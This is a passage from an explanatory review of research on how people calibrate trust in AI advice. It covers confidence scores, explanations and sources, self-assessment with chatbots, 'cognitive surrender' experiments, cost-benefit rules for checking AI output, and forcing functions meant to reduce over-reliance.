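| Right without the analyst | 80 | 75 |
| Right with the analyst | 80 | 85 |

With chatbot A, the analyst's best option is to accept every answer, which gets her 80 right. With chatbot B, she accepts the 60 sure answers, and 57 of them are right. She answers the other 40 herself and gets 70% of them right, which adds 28 for a total of 85.

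Li and Steyvers derive the general case. They assume that the person knows her own accuracy and switches to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than hers:

joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d / 2

Here h is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The distance between the AI's typical confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones is d, which gives an AUC of Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person sets aside answers when the AI's confidence is too low, which removes a share Φ(r) of its right answers and Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones.

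A person who is right 70% of the time reaches 80.2% with an AI that has 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60, but 83.4% with an AI that has 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85. If the less accurate AI's AUC is only 0.75, she reaches 80.1%, so the two AIs are about equally useful.

The argument depends on the person doing well on questions where the AI is unsure, and the formula assumes she is as accurate on those as on any others. In the example, chatbot B is the better choice only if she gets more than 57.5% of its unsure questions right. If she also finds those questions hard and gets only 45% right, she ends up with 75 and would have done better with chatbot A. This seems to have happened in a 2020 experiment cited by Poelitz and colleagues. Confidence scores changed which advice people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, apparently because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.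 If a person is only guessing, she does best by always following the AI, so only its accuracy matters.

Li and Steyvers tested the theory with 110 people who watched coloured dots for three seconds and named the most common colour. They report that an AI with better discrimination improved people's decisions, and that a less accurate AI could help more than a more accurate one. But the participants could judge the dots for themselves, whereas the analyst can't contribute much on housing law unless she asks the lawyer. *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a simulation of doctors working with AI, found that even a fairly weak AI improved their decisions if it expressed high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, but real models don't discriminate that well.

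### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

Explanations and sources could let people judge an answer for themselves, however confident the model is. In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources. The researchers wrote the explanations with GPT-4o.

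| Answer came with | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Confidence in own final answer when AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

When the AI gave only an answer, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations led participants to follow both right and wrong answers more often. Adding sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

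GPT-4o can generate arguments for either side of a question. To get the explanations, the researchers asked it why "yes" was correct and then why "no" was. When there were no sources, participants rated the reasons for right and wrong answers almost equally good (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7), so the ratings didn't indicate which answers were right.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a way to catch the error. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants still followed 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because it rests on only three questions.

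The Brazil example supports a less pessimistic view of explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easier. Fok and Weld likewise argued that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Checking the claim about Brazil takes one division. In the puzzle, the helper knows which piece she asked for, so a precise description of the chosen piece lets her check the move immediately. Those descriptions reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. A fluent account of the council's powers doesn't make checking easier for the analyst, because she would need to know the law to check it.

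The same test applies to the step-by-step reasoning that some chatbots display, which people overrated in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Liu and colleagues list errors in which a model's reasoning contradicts its final answer. A careful reader could catch these, but a long chain of reasoning takes more effort to read. They also cite a study in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could describe how it had weighed different factors about as well as people can, but an accurate description of how a model reached its answer doesn't make the answer correct.

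Explanations may also help people know when to hand a decision over to AI. In two experiments with predictive AI reported in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts who saw how the AI made its predictions became better at judging their own performance and delegated more decisions to the AI.

### Sources that people don't open

In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, links to sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% when there were no links. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the difference may not all be due to the sources. The sources were mostly accurate, but people who opened one still got most of these questions wrong.

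Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility. In the 2024 experiment, one participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title matched its answer. This is risky because AI search engines sometimes cite sources that don't support their answers. The sources in the 2025 experiment were all real and relevant, so links may help less in ordinary use.

Asking the chatbot to defend its answer is easier than opening a source, but it may not help. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain its answer step by step. The participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The analyst would probably do better to ask for the exact passage of the law that each claim relies on, then open the official text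 to check that the passage is there.

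## How people judge their own performance and understanding

Suppose the councillor asks the analyst to defend her finished brief in front of a committee. The chatbot won't be there to answer questions, so she has to judge how well she understands the brief as well as how good it is. When she writes alone, each judgement is a fair guide to the other. With a chatbot, she can produce a good brief that she understands poorly because, as Forshaw argued, she no longer gets stuck on what she doesn't understand.

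Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, calls this "metacognitive decoupling". Koch argues that AI improves what people produce more than what they understand, and that people judge themselves by what they produce. The paper draws on other researchers' findings and adds no new data.

There is some evidence that people lose track of what they contributed when they work with AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites a study in which participants generated and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they were worse at remembering where ideas had come from if they had used AI, especially if they had mixed their own work with the AI's. In a similar result for search engines, a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched the internet overrated how well they could explain things.

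### Law-school questions with and without ChatGPT

The experiments by Fernandes and colleagues are the most direct test of how well people judge their own work with a chatbot. In the first, described earlier, 246 people answered 20 logic questions with GPT-4o. None got more than 16 right, but on average they estimated that they had got 16.5 right.

Most participants did little of the reasoning themselves. About three quarters of the prompts largely repeated the question, and the researchers classed 145 participants as relying heavily on the AI. According to Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

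Participants also made estimates before they started, which helps show where the error came from.

| Questions right out of 20 | Expected before | Estimated after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| AI alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (a different sample) |

Most of the overestimate was there before participants answered any questions. Working through twenty problems with ChatGPT didn't change how well they thought they could do without it, and they believed the AI would have scored higher alone than they had scored with it. They seem mainly to have overrated the AI and then assumed their own scores would be nearly as high, rather than taken credit for its work. But the researchers didn't test them afterwards on the same problems without AI, so the experiment can't show whether they also overrated their understanding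 of the answers.

Fernandes and colleagues did not recruit a group without AI for their first experiment. They compared their participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study instead, and AI users were more biased in that comparison. For the second experiment, they recruited both groups themselves, promised a 50 pence bonus for accurate estimates, and analysed results from 452 people.

| | With AI | Without AI |
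|---|---|---|
| Questions right out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. Koch says the gap between the two widens with AI, but that finding comes from the first experiment, and the second has the fairer comparison. If the confidence ratings are read as probabilities, AI users were less overconfident than people working alone. Their confidence averaged about 85%, and 67% of their answers were right, compared with 75% and 49% for people without AI. One weakness is that the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only five from the group with AI.

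The bonus didn't visibly reduce overestimation. AI users overestimated their performance by 3.5 questions in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Everyone in the second experiment was promised the bonus, so its effect can only be judged by comparing the two experiments. A larger bonus might have worked better.

### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated their performance, while people who did well slightly underestimated theirs. They argued that someone who lacks the skill to answer a question well also lacks the skill to see that her answer is bad.

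Critics think the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone had the same ability and estimated a score of 13, and luck alone spread the actual scores from 9 to 16. The lowest scorers would overestimate by four points and the highest would underestimate by three, even though everyone had equal self-knowledge. Luck also affects real test scores, so some of the lowest scorers were unlucky and some of the highest were lucky.

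With AI, the raw scores still show part of the classic pattern. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest by 1.7. To separate a real difference in self-knowledge from luck, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model in which each person has an underlying skill:

actual share right = Φ(skill)

estimated share right = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution used earlier, turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive bias raises everyone's estimates. If noise is above 1, estimates depend less on skill than they should, so people with little skill overestimate most. If noise is 1, people of every skill level make the same error on the model's scale. Noise was 1.78 in the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 with AI, and bias was 0.23 and 0.45. Putting those values into the formulas gives these estimates:

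| Questions someone really gets right | Her estimate without AI | Her estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, the weakest of these three people overestimates their score and the strongest underestimates it. With AI, all three overestimate by two to three and a half questions. The Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared in this sense only because strong performers became overconfident too. The researchers suggest that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

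The second experiment gives weaker support. Noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, but the plausible ranges overlap (1.18 to 1.96 and 0.93 to 1.36). Researchers dispute whether the classic pattern is an artefact, but either way, people who used AI overestimated their scores by almost four questions on average, and their estimates correlated only modestly with their actual scores (0.32 and 0.34).

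### Does knowing about AI help?

Participants who used AI also filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average would overestimate by about 0.8 of a question more than someone with an average rating. Self-rated skill at using AI was not reliably related to overestimation in either experiment.

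Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, put this much more strongly in the news release: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence." The experiments can't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because participants rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI probably overrate their test scores too. Verí's review, described earlier, found almost no correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge of AI. A better test would teach a randomly chosen group how language models work and compare their estimates of their own scores with everyone else's. The results do suggest that people who feel knowledgeable about AI shouldn't assume they judge their own performance better.

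### If the AI were nearly always right

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models reason much better. Suppose a newer model gets 19.5 of the twenty questions right on average, and people copy its answers, as most of these participants apparently did. If they still estimate 16.5, they would underestimate their scores by three points. A study that measured only bias would then find that AI users are too modest, even though they know no more about their own performance than before.

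Overestimation therefore depends heavily on the model and the questions. Even for GPT-4o, an easier test might have produced no overestimate. Learners in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) underestimated their unaided test scores, whatever kind of help they had practised with.

Poor discrimination between right and wrong answers may last longer. In the second law-school experiment, AUC was almost the same with and without AI, although AI users got many more questions right. An AUC of 0.62 is of little help in finding errors. If people's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, someone who wants to catch half of her wrong answers has to recheck about a third of her right ones. If she had 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, she would recheck about eight answers and find three or four errors. With the newer model, she would recheck about 27 answers for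 every error she found.

Nobody has repeated these experiments with a much better model, which could also change AUC. AUC could fall if the remaining errors are harder to spot, or rise if the model fails only on obviously strange questions. It would also be harder to measure, because researchers can't calculate it for someone who makes no mistakes.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on the opposite case, an AI that is nearly always wrong. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that it would get them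 wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. When the experiment was repeated, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next experiment also measured confidence, and half of the participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
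|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Without AI, people's success rate was low, and their confidence roughly matched it. With AI and no money at stake, their confidence exceeded their success rate by about 66 points. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. In that experiment, only 1% of responses were "I don't know" or something similar, compared with 35% without AI.

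Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants had no way to know how bad the AI was. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever an answer was more than 50% likely to be right, so someone who expected a chatbot to be right 75% of the time should have answered every question. Participants may have been too confident because they overestimated the AI, and answering would have been reasonable given that confidence.

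The fall in correct answers is harder to explain away. When no money was at stake, people without AI got almost three times as many answers right as people with it, so some people with AI must have failed to give answers they knew or could have worked out. When money was at stake, participants asked the AI less often and got more answers right. This suggests they could still use their own judgement when they had a reason to, although the researchers didn't record whether they looked the answers up elsewhere.

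The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions. These models were often right, but all three got the hardest question wrong, which asked what vehicle a character drives in the Italian film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. With models like these, people would usually do better by accepting the model's answer than by saying "I don't know", but they would still be confidently wrong about the vehicle. Nobody has yet tested whether people would hesitate more over that question than over the others.

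### Confidence that spreads from the AI to the user

People's confidence in their own work may also move towards the confidence an AI displays. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made forty predictions alone, forty alongside an AI, and then forty more alone. They stated their confidence in their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The AI was a conventional classifier with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 80%.

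Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer afterwards than at the start. Their accuracy didn't improve. They were right only 64% of the time without help, so anyone who moved up to 80% confidence became 16 points overconfident, even though the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. When participants found out after each question whether they had been right, the effect was weaker, and it was no longer reliable once the AI was gone.

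Everyone in the experiment used the AI in the middle stage, and no group made all 120 predictions alone, so practice could explain some of the change. The effect of feedback still suggests a practical difference between jobs. A programmer often finds out within minutes that her code doesn't run, but the analyst rarely gets such feedback, so there is little to stop her from becoming as confident as the chatbot sounds.

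### Misjudged speed

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported an experiment with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

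In February 2026, METR reported a new experiment with later tools. Developers returning from the first study now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the range of uncertainty included a slowdown. METR warned that the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they might have had to do without it. If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would now be about right, but only because the tools had improved.

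People also misjudge the benefit of AI outside software development. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants chose whether to do simple tasks alone or with AI. They used AI more often than people predicted, and the researchers found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Waiting for a chatbot may feel quicker than working because the user has less to do.

### Who gains from knowing their own ability

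These errors matter for people's decisions as well as their opinions of themselves. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports the age-guessing experiment described earlier, in which 732 people each judged 160 photographs. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, and participants knew it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

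The AI raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained another 1.4 points. People who had low ability and judged it accurately gained the most, at nearly ten points. Overconfident participants did worse particularly when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, while underconfident participants did worse particularly when it was wrong.

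Even with help, 68% of participants did worse than if they had copied the AI every time. For most of them, the most useful thing to know was that the AI was better at the task than they were. About 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.6 points.

Caplin and colleagues then estimated how perfect calibration would affect inequality between participants, measured as the gap in accuracy between the 75th and 25th percentiles. The gap was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it, and they calculated that it would fall to 2.3 if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy. The last figure assumes that well-calibrated people gained more because of their calibration. The researchers randomly assigned AI but not calibration, so there may be another reason, such as those people being more careful.

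The effect may also be smaller among experts. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, AI raised radiologists' accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more, but this result was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses, including one that used expected calibration error. Neither study used a chatbot, where people have to judge their ability at each part of a varied task.

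### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

Researchers have tested calibration training more thoroughly than most other remedies. *Are You Really Sure?* compared a thinking exercise, rewards and real-time feedback as ways to improve calibration. Participants who received this help made better use of AI advice, but they were also more accurate before they saw any. Caplin and colleagues cite other training that improved calibration, some of which took less than an hour. They also cite a 2022 study by Haddara and Rahnev, in which feedback reduced people's bias but did not improve their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

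People can also learn calibration from an AI's example. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show a type that can indicate cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then judged new images alone. During practice, one group saw probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw probabilities that matched it, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

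Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by about five points, mainly because participants gave fewer extreme answers. Their accuracy and discrimination didn't improve reliably more than the other groups' did. Participants probably adopted the AI's level of confidence, as Li and colleagues found people do. A novice who is right about 70% of the time would become overconfident by copying the high confidence that is usually appropriate for an AI that is right 94% of the time.

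An AI that understates its confidence may teach people to be suitably cautious when they work alone, but in the city-photo experiment described earlier, people rejected too much good advice from such an AI. Designers could have the AI understate its confidence in programs that train people and state it accurately in tools for real work. The experiment tested people on the same kind of image in the same study, so it can't show whether the caution would carry over to other work.

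The AI could also ask users to explain an answer back. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the law-school experiments, suggests in the Aalto University release that this would make users face their "illusion of knowledge". The release also suggests encouraging users to send more than one prompt. Fernandes and colleagues tested neither idea.

Explaining back could help because it would make the analyst get stuck again where she doesn't understand. She would have to do it without the chatbot's text in front of her, or she could just paraphrase it. Someone or something would also have to check her explanation, since a fluent but mistaken one could still make her more confident. If the chatbot did the checking, it might accept an explanation that repeated its own error.

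A fair test would have one group explain each answer and another spend the same time rereading it. Both groups would then predict their scores on related questions and answer them without AI. If explaining helps, the first group should predict their scores more accurately and better identify which answers they got wrong. Until someone runs that test, the analyst can try a version herself by closing the chat window before the committee meets and writing down, from memory, why the council has the power to cap rentals.

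## Deciding whether to accept, check or hand over

Whatever the analyst believes about her chatbot and herself, she has to decide whether to accept its paragraph, check it, ask someone else to check it, or write it herself. Checking everything would use up most of the time the chatbot saves, so her choice has to depend on how much time and effort a check takes, how likely a mistake is, and how much harm it would do.

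### When a check is worth the time

Suppose the chatbot supplies a figure that would cost the analyst an hour of corrections if it turned out to be wrong. She can check it in five minutes, and her checks catch 80% of wrong figures. A check is worthwhile when

believed error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

If she believes that 5% of such figures are wrong, she expects a check to save 0.05 × 60 × 0.8 = 2.4 minutes. The check takes five minutes, so she skips it. If 15% of the figures are actually wrong, a check saves 7.2 minutes on average, and she should have checked. The break-even error rate is 5 / (60 × 0.8), or about 10%.

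A user who underestimates how many of an AI's figures are wrong may sensibly skip checking them, given what she believes. Her mistake is in the belief, which an observer can't see, because she would behave the same way if only 5% of the figures were wrong and she were right to skip the check. A skipped check is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless the observer also knows the error rate and the stakes.

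A mistaken belief about how often an AI is wrong can be harmless. Someone who thinks 20% of its figures are wrong when the true rate is 40% is badly calibrated, but this makes no difference if she would check them at either rate. Calibration matters most when the break-even point, the error rate above which checking is worth the effort, lies between the rate she believes and the true one.

She can misjudge the other quantities too. She knows little law, so her own reading of the legal paragraph might catch only 20% of errors. The break-even rate then rises to 42%, and rereading the paragraph is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is higher than that. But she shouldn't simply accept it. Suppose the council's lawyer needs half an hour and catches 95% of errors, and the council would lose forty hours of work to a false legal claim. Asking the lawyer is then worthwhile whenever the chance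 of an error is above 1.3%. If the analyst counts only the hour she would lose herself, she will ask too rarely. Quicker checks also lower the break-even rate. An explanation that let her verify the original figure in one minute would lower it from 10% to 2%.

The same calculation applies to deciding whether to hand over the work. Suppose she could write a section of the brief herself in 40 minutes, with a 5% chance of a serious error, or spend five minutes prompting the chatbot to draft it, with a 15% chance of one.

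| | Minutes of work | Expected minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it herself | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Accepts the chatbot's draft | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Checks the chatbot's draft | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 |

Handing over and checking is the best option here, by about 31 minutes. But writing the section would also teach her the material, and she has to defend the brief in front of a committee. If learning the same material another way would take her more than 31 minutes, she should write the section herself. Cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an external aid, is often sensible, but Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a 2024 model by Gilbert in which people decide whether to offload by weighing the benefit of a memory aid against the effort of using it.

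### Experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3 for reasoning that AI does outside the brain. They distinguish offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, from "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

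The combined results of three preregistered experiments cover 1,372 people. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, although ten cents comes to mind first.

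Participants with AI access could open a GPT-4o chat window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short, confident explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use an AI chat window, which they opened for just over half of the questions. After opening it, they followed 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with AI were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% against 65% for people working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall as the AI gave more wrong answers.

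The second experiment added time pressure by giving 228 of the 485 participants only 30 seconds for each question. On a question without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, people who used the chat at least twice still got 71% right when the AI was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the chat, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

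In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they were shown, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones.

| Share of questions right | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
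| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, control | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The checking rule helps explain these results. A deadline makes it harder to spare time for checking, payment makes mistakes more costly, and feedback corrects false beliefs about how often the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

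Even with payment and feedback, participants did 19 points worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. The gap in the control group was 12 points, but each person answered only one question without AI, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

### Is it a mistake to defer?

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their first experiment illustrates this. The AI was wrong half the time, but people with access to it still got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 46% for people without it. If people had behaved the same way at other error rates, access would have helped them as long as the AI was wrong on fewer than about 64% of questions.

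Participants also had no reason to expect so many errors, since puzzles like these are well known and someone who had used GPT-4o before would probably have expected it to solve them. Nothing was at stake in the first experiment, so participants had little to gain from even a brief check except the satisfaction of being right.

The 80% figure also overstates how often the AI changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, and people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points across all questions, but participants opened the chat for only 53% of them. If the chat had no effect when it stayed closed, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where participants opened it. By this rough estimate, only a third of those who followed a wrong answer would have been right without it.

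When participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments consulted an AI that was wrong, they accepted its answer 73% of the time, which the paper counts as surrender. In another 20% of cases they rejected the answer and got the question right, which it counts as offloading, and in the remaining 7% they rejected it but were still wrong. This classification depends on the final answer and doesn't measure how much anyone thought. A participant who works on the bat puzzle for a minute, arrives at the wrong answer of ten cents and then sees the chatbot agree is counted as surrendering, while someone who copies a right answer without reading the question isn't counted at all. The experiments are therefore good evidence of over-reliance but weaker evidence that people had stopped reasoning.

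Some of this deference was still a mistake. Checking the bat puzzle takes seconds, since a ball at ten cents means a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20. Participants who had a reason to catch errors and knew that errors were common caught twice as many as the others, many of whom could therefore have caught more. People's confidence was also a problem, because in the third experiment they were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. Deferring to a reliable system can be sensible, but it doesn't justify being more confident in its wrong answers than its record warrants.

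People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers in the first two experiments. In the combined analysis, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were better at resisting wrong answers. These differences don't show whose deference was reasonable, because people who are worse at such puzzles also have less to gain from checking the AI's answers.

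Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports a larger claim by Shaw and Nave, that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments don't test this, because they had a chat window beside every puzzle and compared right advice with wrong advice, not the influence of AI with that of intuition.

### What knowledge workers say they do

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. The workers gave 936 examples of using AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses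 into their work, and overseeing the task as a whole.

The checking rule would predict both associations in sensible people. Someone who believes the AI is rarely wrong expects to gain less from a check, and someone who believes she can spot its errors expects to gain more. The survey therefore doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. To show that, researchers would have to compare each worker's confidence with how often the AI was right on her tasks, which can't be determined from workers' own accounts.

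Self-report adds further problems. A worker who accepted a false claim without a second thought has little to remember and report. Some workers may count a quick glance for odd phrasing as "critical thinking", while others count only a search for sources. Each worker also rated both her confidence and her thinking, so someone who likes to see herself as independent might rate herself highly on both. Even if the ratings are accurate, a correlation can't show whether people check less because they trust the AI, or trust it because they seldom check and so seldom find mistakes.

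Surveys of this kind now inform tools for self-examination. In the *PAUSE* (2026) questionnaire, users report how often they check facts they will rely on against an independent source, and how often they question AI reasoning that seems plausible. They also evaluate a claim in a test question, so the questionnaire doesn't depend on self-report alone. One item measures how often users accept answers "in domains where I cannot easily verify" them. A high score could reflect recklessness, or the use of AI for low-stakes questions where checking would be more trouble than a mistake.

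### Making people stop and think

If people check too little, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, which makes them think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The experiment predates chatbots and tested single recommendations, which people can accept or reject as a whole.

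Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on longer work. Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside a draft. In the summer of 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and each error carried over into the draft.

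All participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

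People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from people who had only clicked "Proceed". These results are less clear than the paper's abstract, which says that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

The paper also reports a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants. In that analysis, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45). That may be a labelling mistake, because the adjusted analysis exactly reverses the raw order of the four groups, and also that of the tasks with and without errors. Both reversals would appear if the analysis had counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, in which case it would favour the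 assumptions question. Dropout could have affected either analysis. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the less patient participants gave up, those who stayed would look more careful. The experiment does not establish whether either question is better than none.

Interviews with another 12 people suggest how such questions might help. Five had looked mainly at the draft and paid little attention to the plan. The questions prompted people to go back to the plan, and often to the source material. One participant, who hadn't known where to begin checking, looked again at a single step and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information the task didn't provide. Another complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". In the main experiment, people rated the two questions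 together as most helpful, though the combination was no better at exposing errors.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose a different forcing function. Several AI systems would act as devil's advocates and show the user where they disagree, and the user would decide between them. The proposal has yet to be tested with users. The analyst could use the disagreements to find which paragraph to check, but she would be no better able to settle an argument about housing law between two chatbots than to judge one chatbot's account of it. Systems built on similar models may also make the same mistake, so she would see no disagreement there.

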